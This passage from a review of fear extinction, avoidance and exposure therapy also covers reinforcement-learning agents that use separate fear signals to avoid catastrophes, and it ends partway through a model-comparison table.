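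In a related method, occasional shocks continue during extinction without becoming steadily rarer. Song and colleagues cite two studies in which the method eliminated spontaneous recovery in people. Quintero Felipe, Flores and colleagues report limits to the method in *Limitations of occasional reinforced extinction to alleviate spontaneous recovery and reinstatement effects*. They favour an explanation in which each trial signals what to expect on the next, which is close to Bouton's view that recent trials are part of the context. If this explanation is right, occasional shocks work by teaching people that one shock does not necessarily mean more will follow, and the original fear memory may be unchanged.

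### Changing a memory after a reminder

Another approach is to alter the original memory. According to reconsolidation theory, recalling a memory makes it unstable for a few hours, until the brain stores it again. New information that arrives during this time could become part of the old memory.

In 2009 Marie Monfils and colleagues reported that this worked in rats. They presented the tone once as a reminder, waited between ten minutes and an hour, and then ran ordinary extinction. The rats' fear did not return with time, in a new place or after new shocks. When the wait was six hours or longer, fear recovered as usual. In 2010 Daniela Schiller and colleagues reported a similar result in people, using coloured squares and mild shocks, with the benefit still present a year later. The method attracted a lot of interest because it needs no drugs and adds only a short break to a standard procedure.

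The result with people has not held up well. In 2020 Anastasia Chalkia and colleagues published a registered replication, a study whose plan a journal reviews before data collection begins. They repeated the most important conditions of Schiller's experiment with a larger sample, and the reminder did not reduce the return of fear. They also published a verification report on the original data, which showed that Schiller and colleagues had not excluded participants in the way their article described, and that the main finding depended on which participants were excluded. These reports leave little reason to treat the original experiment as evidence that a reminder changes fear memories in people.

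*A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories* reports on mice that had feared a sound for a month. When mice explored an unfamiliar arena two hours before the reminder and extinction, they later showed no spontaneous recovery, renewal or reinstatement of the fear, but each group had only nine or ten animals.

Latent-cause theory offers another reason a reminder might help. *The computational nature of memory modification* applies the theory to such procedures. According to Song and colleagues, the break after the reminder gives the animal time to become more confident that the old cause is active, so it uses the quiet tones that follow to revise that cause. The reminder would then have much the same purpose as the early shocks on the gradual schedule.

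Researchers usually test whether a memory has changed by trying to bring the fear back. *Interference Conditions of the Reconsolidation Process in Humans* explains that fear should return after ordinary extinction but not if the original memory is damaged. A return of fear shows that the old memory survived, but if fear stays away, the old memory may have changed or the animal may have a better extinction memory that it can retrieve in more situations. The same uncertainty applies to the gradual extinction experiments.

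### How far extinction spreads to similar stimuli

Someone bitten by an Alsatian will probably try to overcome the fear with other dogs, since few people want to go back to the one that bit them. Whether this helps depends on how extinction generalizes. *Spreading the reduction of fear* (Wong, 2025) reviewed 39 human studies of this question. Extinguishing fear of the original CS+ (here, the dog that bit) usually reduces fear of its lookalikes as well. Extinguishing fear of a lookalike has a limited effect on fear of the CS+ and of other lookalikes, and using several lookalikes often does not overcome this limit.

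One explanation treats each stimulus as a collection of features. Suppose the Alsatian has pointed ears, a dark back, a long muzzle and a deep bark, and each feature contributes a quarter of the fear. A husky shares the ears and the muzzle. Quiet visits to the husky remove the fear attached to those two features, which leaves half of the fear of the Alsatian. A Rottweiler that shares only the dark back and the deep bark is as frightening as before. Quiet visits to the Alsatian would have removed the fear of all four features, and so of both other dogs. On this theory, quiet visits to both the husky and the Rottweiler should also remove all of the fear, so the disappointing results with several lookalikes suggest the theory is incomplete.

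The same asymmetry appears when stimuli do not look alike. In *Generalization of Human Fear Acquisition and Extinction*, Vervoort, Vervliet and colleagues (2014) taught 35 students to sort abstract figures into two arbitrary groups. A shock then followed one figure, and the students came to expect shocks after the rest of its group too. When the experimenters extinguished the original figure, expectations fell for the whole group. When they extinguished a different member, the students stopped expecting a shock after that figure but still expected one after the original, and there was no sign of a benefit for the remaining members.

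This experiment may exaggerate the difference. The students expected a shock less strongly after the related figure than after the original, so each trial without a shock was less surprising and taught them less. Vervoort and colleagues acknowledge that extinction of the related figure may have spread poorly because little extinction had taken place.

Extinguishing fear of the original stimulus also has limits. Wong notes that the effect spreads less to stimuli that look very different from the original. Five studies found substantial fear of lookalikes even after extinction with the original. In four of them the final test came on a later day, so spontaneous recovery may have undone some of the benefit. Good results from single-day experiments may therefore overstate how much relief would remain a week later.

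Generalizing safety narrowly can protect a learner, because meeting one harmless husky gives it little evidence about Rottweilers. It becomes a burden when most of the lookalikes are harmless, since the learner has to discover this one lookalike at a time. In the model of Norbury and colleagues, harmful outcomes also generalize much further than uneventful ones. But that model would not predict that extinguishing fear of the original danger reduces fear of its lookalikes so much. The difference may arise because the dangerous shapes in their task remained dangerous throughout.

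### Replacing the harm with something pleasant

Counterconditioning replaces the expected harm with something pleasant, whereas extinction only omits it. Keller, Hennings and colleagues (2021), in *Rewarded extinction increases amygdalar connectivity and stabilizes long-term memory traces*, compared the two methods in the same 25 volunteers. At first, pictures in both categories, animals and tools, came with a shock two thirds of the time. The shocks then stopped. Each picture from one category was now followed by a pleasant image, such as a peaceful landscape, and pictures from the other category were followed by nothing.

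A day later the volunteers saw new animals and tools. They expected fewer shocks from the category that had been paired with pleasant images, and showed less bodily arousal. About a month after the experiment began, 23 of them were tested again. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex still resembled the pattern from the extinction session for the category paired with pleasant images, but not for the other. Keller and colleagues interpret this as a more stable safety memory, although a stable pattern of brain activity does not by itself mean people were less afraid.

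Reward does not appear to remove the original fear memory either. When Bouton and colleagues followed tone-shock pairings with tone-food pairings, rats stopped fearing the tone, but the fear returned after 28 days, after new shocks, or when the rats were put back in the box where they had first been shocked. Experiments comparing reward with ordinary extinction in rodents have had mixed results. Keller and colleagues cite one in which less fear returned after reward and another in which more did.

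## Extinction when avoidance is allowed or prevented: laboratory studies and exposure therapy

The rats in the gradual extinction experiments heard every tone because they could not escape. A person with a phobia can usually stay at home, leave early or take a precaution. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, a 2019 review, notes that most experiments on human fear conditioning offer no such choice. They measure sweating, startle or expectations, but not whether people would still avoid the cue if they could.

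In therapy, a safety behaviour is a precaution that someone takes in a feared situation, such as speaking quietly at a party or carrying anxiety pills. The person still faces the situation and nothing bad happens, so extinction should follow, and several experiments have tested whether it does.

### When the precaution gets the credit

Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, taught volunteers that certain stimuli led to an electric shock and that pressing a button prevented it. They then presented one of these stimuli without shocks. One group could press the button during this phase and a control group could not. When both groups later faced the stimulus without the button, the control group expected a shock less and sweated less, as usual. The group that had been able to press the button still expected a shock and sweated strongly, an effect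 Lovibond and colleagues call protection from extinction.

The formula that Moutoussis and colleagues used for visits to a café shows why a precaution can have this effect. Suppose a volunteer thinks the shock is equally likely to be on or off, and that if it is on, the stimulus will bring a shock on 80% of trials. One shock-free trial without the button raises the probability that the shock is off from 50% to 83%. If the volunteer presses a button that always prevents the shock, the trial will be shock-free either way, so the volunteer learns nothing and the probability stays at 50%. A button that only halved the chance of a shock would slow learning without stopping it. One shock-free trial would raise the probability to 63%, and three would raise it to 82%.

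*Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* reports two experiments on this distinction. In both, safety behaviour that ruled out the harm prevented extinction learning. The paper also describes the wider evidence on safety behaviours as inconsistent, and some of the experiments below show why.

### Avoidance that came back

If pressing the button keeps the fear from fading, one remedy is to remove the button until the fear is gone. Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, tried this in two experiments with 20 people each. Participants saw a picture of an office in which a desk lamp turned blue or yellow. The experimenters told them that blue meant a shock and yellow meant safety.

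| Phase | Trials per colour | Button | Shock after blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear conditioning | 2 | absent | always |
| Avoidance learning | 8 | present | unless clicked |
| Response prevention | 8 or 12 | absent | never |
| Avoidance test | 4 | present | never |
| Final test | 4 | absent | never |

Participants rated the blue lamp as less and less dangerous while they were learning to click. The ratings jumped when the button disappeared (response prevention), then fell gradually as no shocks came. When the button returned, they clicked for the blue lamp again, though less often than before. After the button disappeared a second time, they rated the blue lamp as more dangerous than they had at the end of response prevention.

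Some fear remained even after 12 trials of response prevention, and it may have been enough to bring the clicking back. Clicking also had no downside. By the threshold formula from the first section, avoidance with no downside is worthwhile at any chance of danger above zero, so anyone not completely certain of safety should click. The clicks are therefore weak evidence of an error. They still matter for treatment, because a therapist can easily miss a small precaution, such as carrying pills, that can leave a patient vulnerable to relapse.

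In the second experiment, the button stayed on the screen during response prevention, and the experimenters asked people not to click it. Avoidance fell more than in the first experiment. Vervliet and Indekeu suggest that learning not to avoid is more effective when the means of avoiding is visible. This suggestion rests on a comparison between two small experiments, so it needs a direct test.

Across all 40 participants, those with higher trait anxiety clicked more often to avoid the safe yellow lamp, which was needless (a correlation of 0.35), but they did not click more often for the blue one. After response prevention, clicks for the safe lamp were no longer linked to anxiety, and the more anxious participants had reduced them the most. Response prevention may therefore have worked best on the clicks that were never useful, though this analysis was exploratory.

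### Rats that gave up food to be safe

López-Moraga, Luyten and Beckers (2024), in *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, used a task with a realistic trade-off between avoiding shock and getting food. Hungry male rats first learned to press a lever for food. A tone then signalled a foot shock, which a rat could avoid by stepping onto a platform, where it could not reach the lever. Each of these avoiders had a partner that had no platform and received a shock whenever the avoider did. The two groups, each of about a dozen rats, therefore experienced the same tones and shocks and differed only in whether they could avoid the shocks.

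By the end of two days of training, the avoiders spent 70–75% of the tone on the platform. The experimenters then switched off the shocks. In the first experiment they also removed the platform, but in the other two the avoiders kept it. In the second experiment, freezing declined at a similar rate in both groups and the rats went back to pressing the lever, although López-Moraga and colleagues had expected the platform to interfere with extinction. By the third day of extinction in that experiment, no avoider still spent more than half of the tone on the platform.

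The rats did not clearly benefit from having been able to avoid, either. In the second experiment, the avoiders returned to the lever more readily than their partners after a new shock, but in the third they did not. When the rats in the third experiment heard the tone again a week after an extinction session, fear had recovered to a similar degree in both groups. With so few rats per group, a moderate difference in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

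López-Moraga and colleagues suggest that the platform did not impair extinction because staying on it meant losing food. A hungry rat has a reason to step off the platform while the tone is sounding, and when it does, it learns that no shock comes. A dog in the shuttle box had no comparable reason to stay where it was.

Their task also differed from the older ones in that the tone kept playing after the rat stepped onto the platform. In many avoidance experiments, the action that prevents the shock also ends the warning signal, which *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* identifies as a common confound. Training was also short, at only two days. Laboratories that trained rats on the platform for ten days found that about a quarter of them kept avoiding after extinction. Another study of the platform task found avoidance more resistant to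 extinction in female rats than in males.

An earlier experiment with the platform suggests that the loss of food is not the full explanation. Vervliet and Indekeu report that Bravo-Rivera and colleagues removed the platform and played the tone without shocks until their rats no longer froze at it. The rats resumed avoidance when the platform was returned, although it still meant losing food.

### What a cost changes

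Pittig (2019), in *Incentive-based extinction of safety behaviors*, tested directly what happens when avoidance makes people miss rewards. Participants learned to fear a warning signal and then to prevent the unpleasant outcome with a safety behaviour. For 48 of them, using the safety behaviour then also meant missing rewards. For the other 50, the control group, it meant missing only a neutral outcome. The unpleasant outcome then stopped. The control group kept using the safety behaviour and did not learn that the signal had become safe. The rewards group used it much less, although they had become just as afraid of the signal. They learned that the signal was safe, and were less afraid when the safety behaviour later became unavailable.

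Pittig and Dehler (2019), in *Same fear responses, less avoidance*, found that the effect can outlast the rewards. Their 223 participants repeatedly chose between a risky option, which led to a shock 70% of the time, and a safe one. In two of the three groups, the risky option also offered a better chance of a larger imaginary prize. Those groups chose the two options about equally often, while the group without prizes increasingly avoided the risky one.

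The shocks then stopped without notice, and so did the prizes in one of the two reward groups. Participants could choose the safe option up to ten times before the experimenters made them try the risky one. In the group that had never had prizes, 37 of 71 people used all ten safe choices, compared with 18 of 72 in the group whose prizes continued and 20 of 79 in the group whose prizes stopped. All three groups expected shocks to a similar degree when they first returned to the risky option, so the prizes had changed what people did without making them less afraid.

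Some people keep avoiding even when it takes more time and effort. Lemmens, Smeets and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding at all costs?*, had volunteers walk around a virtual room collecting coins. A risky screen gave five coins but often showed a film of a cook scalding herself. A safe screen gave only one coin in the first study and three in the second, so people who avoided the film needed more time and effort to finish. People avoided less when the difference in coins was larger. But in both studies, those who still avoided continued to expect the film. This comparison was exploratory, and these people may have been more fearful from the start.

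The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that learners avoid less when avoiding means giving something up, and that they learn from the times they don't avoid. The avoidance that remains can still keep the fear from extinguishing. Patients often lose jobs and friendships through avoidance and still keep it up, which counts against the stronger conclusion of López-Moraga and colleagues that avoidance in patients is no cause for worry if it requires a large enough sacrifice. If avoidance is worth the sacrifice only when the chance of danger is above 10%, someone who estimates that chance at 30% will keep avoiding and never find out that the estimate is too high.

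### Avoiding the signs of a danger

Avoidance often begins well before the feared thing appears. Someone with a dog phobia may take a long detour around a park in case there are dogs in it. Wong and Pittig (2023), in *Reducing avoidance of learnt fear*, asked whether losing the fear would also end this early avoidance.

Their 53 participants first learned that each of three drawings predicted a particular coloured shape. The experimenters then paired two of the shapes with shocks and kept the third safe. Next, they extinguished one of the two dangerous shapes by showing it six times without a shock, while continuing to pair the other with shocks. Finally, participants saw the drawings again and chose how strongly to avoid the shape that came next, on a scale from 0 to 100%. A participant who chose 65% had a 35% chance of seeing the shape but gave up 65% of a cash reward.

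People avoided the drawing linked to the extinguished shape much less than the one linked to the still-dangerous shape, but more than the one linked to the safe shape. The difference from the dangerous drawing was about two and a half times as large as the difference from the safe one, so extinction had removed most of the avoidance. The rest may reflect a lingering belief that the extinguished shape could bring a shock. By the end of extinction, participants sweated no more at that shape than at the safe one, but they still thought a shock somewhat more likely. They had also avoided the drawing linked to the extinguished shape slightly more than the safe one before any shocks, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

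### Fear after the precaution

Mowrer's theory holds that relief rewards avoidance. Franke, Melzig and Benke (2024), in *Persistent defensive reactivity during extensive avoidance training as a potential mechanism*, looked for that relief in 24 volunteers. One shape signaled a shock to the left arm and another signaled a shock to the right. Partway through each presentation, the volunteer had one second to press the matching button. A correct press prevented the shock only 80% of the time, and the shape stayed on the screen afterwards.

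Each shape appeared 30 times, and volunteers pressed on 99% of the dangerous trials. While waiting for the chance to press, they startled more easily on the first trial but not on later ones. After the press, their startle response stayed high throughout training. Franke and colleagues conclude that a safety behaviour can persist without relief. They suggest that fear that returns after one precaution may prompt the next, creating a vicious circle.

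This fear was partly justified, since one press in five failed. The experiment had no comparison group with a button that always worked, which might have produced relief. The volunteers also could not take a further precaution after pressing, so the vicious circle remains a hypothesis.

The experimenters then disconnected one of the two shock electrodes in full view of the volunteers. Franke and colleagues excluded from the analysis one person who kept pressing for the shape that had become harmless. The others pressed on 0% of trials with that shape and on 99% of trials with the shape that was still dangerous. Thirty repetitions had therefore not turned the response into a habit for most people, who stopped the useless presses at once because they had clear information about which shape was still dangerous. A therapist can't show a patient so directly that the danger is absent, so the patient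 has to infer it from experience.

### Exposure with response prevention

Exposure with response prevention is designed to provide that experience. The therapist and patient first identify the feared situations and everything the patient does to feel safe in them. The patient then enters those situations without taking the precautions, usually starting with the easier situations. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may touch a door handle without washing their hands afterward. Someone who fears being trapped in a crowd may sit far from the exit in a theatre. The therapist relies on instructions and the patient's agreement, so the procedure is more like Vervliet and Indekeu's second experiment than the glass barrier in the dogs' shuttle box.

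Pittig and Wong (2021), in *Incentive-based, instructed, and social observational extinction of avoidance*, compared ways of getting people to stop avoiding. The 160 volunteers first learned to prevent a shock by pressing a button, and then the experimenters switched the shock off without telling them. One group could earn 10 cents for each trial in which they didn't press the button. A second group was told not to press it, to test whether the shock would come. A third watched a film of someone not pressing it, and a fourth received no help.

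All three methods reduced avoidance more than no help did. The money and the instruction had strong effects, even though people were still afraid when they stopped avoiding. Both also led to less fear once avoidance became impossible. The film reduced avoidance only moderately and left people more afraid at that final stage. The instruction was a laboratory version of the reason therapists give patients for exposure, and the result suggests that this reason can be effective without payment.

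### The inhibitory learning account

Michelle Craske and colleagues developed the inhibitory learning account of how exposure works. It builds on Bouton's conclusion that extinction adds a second memory without removing the first. Under this account, the therapist tries to make the new memory, which inhibits the old one, strong and easy to retrieve outside the clinic.

According to the account, people learn most when the outcome differs most from what they predicted. Before each exposure, the patient therefore makes a specific prediction, such as "if I stand next to this dog for five minutes, it will bite me", because a vague one such as "it will be awful" is harder to disprove. The exposure should last long enough to test the prediction, even if the patient is still anxious at the end. Afterwards, the patient compares the prediction with what happened.

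The account also explains why patients should drop safety behaviours. Suppose someone puts the chance of a bite at 80% without a stick and at 10% with one, and corrects half of each prediction error. If they visit without the stick and aren't bitten, their 80% estimate falls to 40%. If they carry the stick and aren't bitten, only the 10% estimate falls, to 5%, and they still expect an 80% chance of a bite without the stick.

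Craske and colleagues also recommend varying the stimuli and the places, so that the patient meets several dogs in several parks. This is meant to limit renewal when the patient later meets a dog somewhere else. The laboratory support for varying the stimuli is weaker, since Wong's review found that extinction with several lookalikes often spreads no further than extinction with one. Experiments by Vervliet and Indekeu suggest that having no way to avoid may act as a context, so that what someone learns there does not carry over to ordinary life. Patients may therefore also need practice in situations that they could leave but choose not to.

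In 2023 Vanessa Brown, Rebecca Price and Alexandre Dombrovski proposed a different account, in which anxiety disorders are mainly disorders of learning about uncertainty. They argue that exposure works by correcting how people choose between exploring an uncertain, possibly harmful situation and staying with what they know. For example, two people may both put the chance of a dog bite at 20%, one after meeting five dogs and the other after meeting five hundred. The first would learn much more from meeting another dog, so treating the lack of evidence as a reason to stay away is a mistake. If the proposal is right, successful exposure should lower people's estimate of one particular danger and also make them more willing to investigate other uncertain situations.

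### Starting with some protection

Exposure therapy reduces fear in many patients. Vervliet and Indekeu cite meta-analyses that confirm its overall effectiveness, but they describe the rates of relapse and non-response as relatively high. Some patients also drop out before they can benefit. In a study of 2,606 patients cited by López-Moraga and colleagues, three in ten completed fewer than eight sessions of prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. Clinicians attributed 45% of the dropout to distress or avoidance. These figures cover only one treatment, and the clinicians may have been wrong about why patients left.

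For this reason, some researchers think that therapists should allow safety behaviours at the start. López-Moraga and colleagues cite evidence that these behaviours can make patients more willing to go through with exposure. They also cite work suggesting that safety behaviours need not make the outcome worse and may even improve it by giving patients a sense of control. Blakey and Abramowitz (2016) review the traditional arguments against allowing them, which are that a patient may credit the precaution for the safe outcome, take in less of what happens, and read the precaution as a sign of danger.

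The arithmetic from the button example suggests a compromise in which the patient uses a precaution at first and drops it later. If a precaution halves the chance of harm, a patient learns about as much from three harmless visits with it as from one without it. A patient who would otherwise refuse to go therefore learns more by going with the precaution, but one who could manage without it will learn more slowly by keeping it, and will learn nothing if it seems to rule out harm. For example, a thick glove might be useful for a first meeting with a dog if the patient takes it off at a later one. The clinical evidence on this question is mixed.

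### Keeping warranted caution

Advising people to drop a precaution makes sense only if the danger is small. In Pittig and Dehler's experiment, people who were offered prizes received more shocks than the others while the shocks were still on. They chose the risky option in half of their 40 choices, and it delivered a shock 70% of the time, so they could expect about 14 shocks. The prizes helped them discover that the option was safe only later, after the shocks had stopped.

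Therapists can limit this problem by choosing exposures whose actual risk is low. A patient who fears dogs can begin with a calm dog that the therapist knows, and need not practise with a growling stray. A patient who fears germs can touch a door handle, which most people do every day, without handling hospital waste. No therapist could deliberately cause some feared outcomes, such as a heart attack, so the patient has to test the fear through harmless sensations, such as a racing pulse after climbing stairs. Someone with heart disease would need medical advice first.

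Unlike the dogs that were punished for jumping, a patient who has tested specific predictions about friendly dogs still has good reason to avoid a growling one. The experiments that kept one danger active support this, because people continued to avoid the drawing that led to a dangerous shape and pressed the button that protected the arm still connected to the shock. They had learned which cue was now safe from a few clearly marked trials, whereas a patient may have to tell a playful dog from an aggressive one by much less obvious signs.

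## Agents with a separate fear signal that weakens as uncertainty falls

Some artificial agents avoid a danger for so long that they forget it, and so lose warranted caution even though nobody has tried to make them bolder. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) described this problem in deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate Q, the value of each action in each state.

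A neural network computes all its estimates from one set of weights. Once the agent avoids a danger, examples of it make up a shrinking share of the training data, and updates for other states gradually shift the estimate for the dangerous state until the agent enters it again. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the penalty disappears from training along with the examples. An agent that keeps a separate table entry for each state doesn't have this problem.

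Lipton and colleagues showed this with a simple game. A player on a hill steps left or right and earns more the higher they stand, but falls off if they go too far right. The best rule is to step right when below a certain point and left when above it. A deep Q-network soon learned to avoid the edge, but with further training it went back to always moving right.

### A second network for danger

Their remedy, called intrinsic fear, adds a second network, F, which estimates how likely a state is to lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. After each catastrophe, the agent puts the last few states before it in a danger store and the earlier ones in a safe store. Half of F's training examples always come from the danger store, however rare catastrophes have become. The first network then learns from the target

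r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where r is the reward for the last step, s′ is the state it led to, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action there. The constant λ (lambda) sets the strength of the fear.

On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. The method also helped agents balance a pole on a moving cart, but only when the danger store included states from long enough before each failure. When it held only the last 5 states, the fear sometimes came too late for the cart to recover, so Lipton and colleagues used the last 20. Fear also raised scores in three Atari games, although in Seaquest the agents died about as often as they did without it.

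Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward an agent can lose because of the fear signal. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, F is accurate, and the best policy spends a share ε of its time in danger states, the average reward falls by at most λε. With λ at 0.5, as in the Atari games, and ε at 2%, the loss is at most 0.01. On the hill, λ was 40, so the limit is uninformative once ε reaches 2.5%, because λε then equals 1, the highest possible reward.

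Training F on equal numbers of danger and safe states can also make it overestimate danger. Suppose an agent has visited a certain spot 100 times, 10 of them just before a catastrophe. If the danger store holds 100 states and the safe store 10,000, the spot makes up 10% of the danger store and 0.9% of the safe store. F would then estimate the probability of danger there as 10/(10 + 0.9), or 92%, when the true rate is 10%.

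If the agent then avoids the spot and stores 90,000 safe states from elsewhere, the spot's share of the safe store drops to 0.09% and the estimate rises to 99%. Avoidance alone can strengthen a false belief here because the balanced training discards information about how rare catastrophes are. Moutoussis and colleagues argued that this cannot happen in a learner that follows Bayes' rule. Lipton and colleagues measured catastrophes and reward, which would not reveal such needless fear unless it lowered the score.

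### Learning fear from someone else's example

An agent with intrinsic fear must suffer some catastrophes before it has any examples of danger to store. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) instead gave their agent examples of dangerous behaviour in advance. They used a simulated sidewalk where a wrong move ends the episode without any penalty, so an ordinary agent gets no signal that it has died. A memory network first learned from 38 short sequences that approach this ending and 38 that do not. Whenever the agent's last few steps resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough, the network gave it a negative reward.

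*Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) developed the method further, with 26 demonstrations. In both versions, a threshold sets how confident the network must be before it applies the penalty. For example, a network that is 70% confident that the behaviour is dangerous applies the penalty at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.95. The table shows the average number of steps the agents survived, out of a maximum of 150 in the 2025 experiment.

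| Agent | 2025, all episodes | 2026, last 200 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 117 |
| Fear penalty at every step | 61 | 44 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 129 | 126 |
| Threshold 0.60 | 135 | 142 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 108 | 134 |

The agents penalized at every step died sooner than those with no fear signal. If every step is penalized and death is not, the best policy is to end the episode quickly. A fear signal is therefore useful only if it is absent in safe places.

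The 2025 paper likens a low threshold to generalized anxiety disorder, since it should make the agent afraid of anything that loosely resembles the danger. The results don't clearly support this, because agents with the lowest threshold did not survive longest, and they found the goal more consistently than those with the middle threshold. All the agents earned close to zero reward on average, so even those that survived longer did not succeed at the task.

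In a car-racing game, cars that learned fear from examples of driving off the road lasted 18 to 25 steps, compared with 33 without it, because the penalty for being near the edge conflicted with the need to stay on the track. Sanchez and colleagues also acknowledge that their method has no extinction. They freeze the memory network before the agent starts learning, so the fear signal stays the same even if experience contradicts it, although a large enough ordinary reward can outweigh it.

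### Two learners and a weight that changes

The Pavlovian Avoidance Learning model lets the influence of fear vary. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, built it from two learners. The first, the instrumental learner, estimates the value of each action from rewards and punishments together:

δ = R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

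Here R is the reward, which is negative for pain, and δ (delta) is the prediction error. The second, the Pavlovian learner, ignores rewards and estimates only how much pain to expect from a state:

p = −min(R, 0)

Vₚ(s) ← Vₚ(s) + α(p + γVₚ(s′) − Vₚ(s))

Vₚ is positive when the agent expects pain, unlike the values in earlier sections. Because the two learners are separate, a large reward beyond a painful place can raise Q without cancelling Vₚ.

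In each state, some actions count as withdrawal. The weight ω (omega), between 0 and 1, mixes the two learners into a score for each action:

score of a withdrawal action = (1 − ω)Q(s, a) + ωVₚ(s)

score of any other action = (1 − ω)Q(s, a)

In Mowrer's theory, an animal learns to avoid because relief from fear is rewarding. Fear in this model instead pushes the agent directly towards withdrawal, regardless of what withdrawal has achieved before.

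Suppose going forward has a value of 0.6, withdrawing has 0.4, and Vₚ is 0.5. The table uses a softmax with a temperature of 0.1 to turn the scores into choices.

| ω | Score of going forward | Score of withdrawing | Chance of going forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 1% |

The agent knows in every row that going forward is worth more. Above an ω of about 0.29, it usually withdraws anyway.

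In the flexible version, ω depends on how surprised the agent has recently been. The agent keeps a running average, Ω, of the size of its prediction errors:

Ω ← (1 − cα)Ω + cα|δ|

ω = min(κΩ, 1)

The constant c sets how quickly the average changes, and κ (kappa) converts that average into a weight. Outcomes are surprising when an agent is new to a place and become predictable as it learns, so fear should have the most influence early on.

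### Pain and steps in a grid

Mahajan and colleagues tested the model on a grid with a goal worth +1 in one corner and squares that gave 0.1 units of pain each. One move in ten went sideways instead of in the chosen direction. They measured safety by the total pain over 1,000 episodes and efficiency by the total number of steps to reach the goal.

With ω fixed at 0.1 or 0.5, the agent suffered less pain than one without fear. It was safer at 0.5 than at 0.1 but took more steps. At 0.9 it did badly on both measures. Its fear kept it from heading for the goal, and since the episode ended only at the goal, it wandered longer and had more chances to land on painful squares. The flexible agent was almost as safe as the agent with ω at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps.

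The weight on the agent's fear signal settled at 0.42 instead of falling to zero, because random sideways moves kept surprising the agent even after it had learned all it could about the grid. The rule that sets the weight cannot distinguish an unfamiliar place from an inherently unpredictable one, and Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not separate different kinds of uncertainty.

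The rule also raises ω after unexpected rewards. With the published settings (α = 0.1, c = 0.6, κ = 6.5), the agent's first step onto a painful square raises ω only to 0.04, but reaching the goal without any earlier surprise raises it to 0.39, because the unexpected reward is ten times as large as the pain. Ω starts at zero in these settings, so the agent begins with no fear and would be poorly protected against a fatal first mistake.

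The comparison is somewhat biased towards the flexible agent, because Mahajan and colleagues searched for the values of c and κ that gave the best balance of pain and steps in each grid. They claim only that suitable values exist. An appendix to *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* shows that nearby values also work. It also reports a test in which the goal moved to another corner halfway through. The flexible agent found the new position efficiently, while the agent with ω fixed at 0.5 was much more rigid.

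Another simulation in the appendix imitates chronic pain. The agent can stay still, which leaves it in pain, or move to a goal. The agent with constant fear often stayed still, while the one with flexible fear escaped. Avoidance itself caused the harm, as it does when a patient's fear of movement prevents recovery.

### How constant fear hides a distant reward

Mahajan and colleagues used a T-shaped maze to study how constant fear affects learning. The left arm led to a reward of 0.1. The right arm led to a reward of 1, but even the safest route there caused at least 0.5 in pain. Allowing for the delay, the right arm was slightly better, and an agent without fear chose the two about equally often. As the fixed weight on fear increased, agents went right less often and learned lower values for the squares leading to the larger reward.

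This happens because the agent learns about pain faster than about distant reward. If five squares lead to the reward, the agent feels the pain on its first trip and lowers its estimates at once. The effect of the reward spreads back by at most one square per trip, so it can't raise the estimate for the first square before the fifth trip.

Fear makes those trips rare. If an agent has an 80% chance of continuing past each of the five squares, it reaches the reward on about one attempt in three. At 40%, it does so on about one attempt in 98. The agent's low estimate of the right arm then seems to justify avoiding that arm, but the estimate is low mostly because the agent has rarely visited it, as in the hot stove effect.

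Mahajan and colleagues see the preference for the left arm as partly an advantage, because it limits how much pain the agent accepts for a later reward. The agent lost little in this maze because the two arms were worth almost the same. But an agent that always turned back before reaching the reward on the right would not learn its value, even if it were 100.

In the reviews published with the preprint *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision making*, one reviewer pointed out that an ordinary learner without a separate fear signal might behave just as safely if it gave each punishment more weight. Mahajan and colleagues accepted this and do not claim that a separate fear system is necessary. The reviewer also objected that the model limits accumulated pain but not sudden destruction, because a large enough reward can still lead the agent to take a fatal risk. Constrained reinforcement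 learning, which a later section covers, sets explicit limits on harm instead.

Another reviewer asked where the withdrawal actions come from. In the grids, the agent learned them beforehand by training only on punishments, which would require a lot of contact with danger. Mahajan and colleagues treat this stage as a stand-in for evolution, but a robot would need a simulator or built-in reflexes.

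### Touching jellyfish in virtual reality

To find out whether people adjust their fear in this way, Mahajan and colleagues gave 28 volunteers a task in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared in one of four colours, and the volunteer either touched it or pulled their hand back. For two of the colours, the right action led to a painful shock 20% of the time and the wrong one 80% of the time. For the other two, the chance of a shock in the first half of the experiment was 50% whatever the volunteer did. In the second half, these colours also had a right action.

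The volunteers received 89 shocks on average. Choosing at random would have led to about 120, and always choosing correctly to about 66. Mahajan and colleagues expected fear to make people withdraw too often and too quickly, especially while two of the colours were uncontrollable.

Simple measures did not confirm this. The tendency to withdraw in the first half narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.0504) and showed no sign of declining later (p = 0.76). The corresponding reaction-time results were not significant either (p = 0.09 and p = 0.15). Mahajan and colleagues attribute this to noise, since the measures do not separate fearful withdrawals from random ones.

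They then compared four models of each person's choices, using a score that estimates how well a model would predict new data (lower is better).

| Model | Choices only | Choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from outcomes | 8,202 | 12,539 |
| Plus a constant tendency to approach or withdraw | 7,960 | 12,303 |
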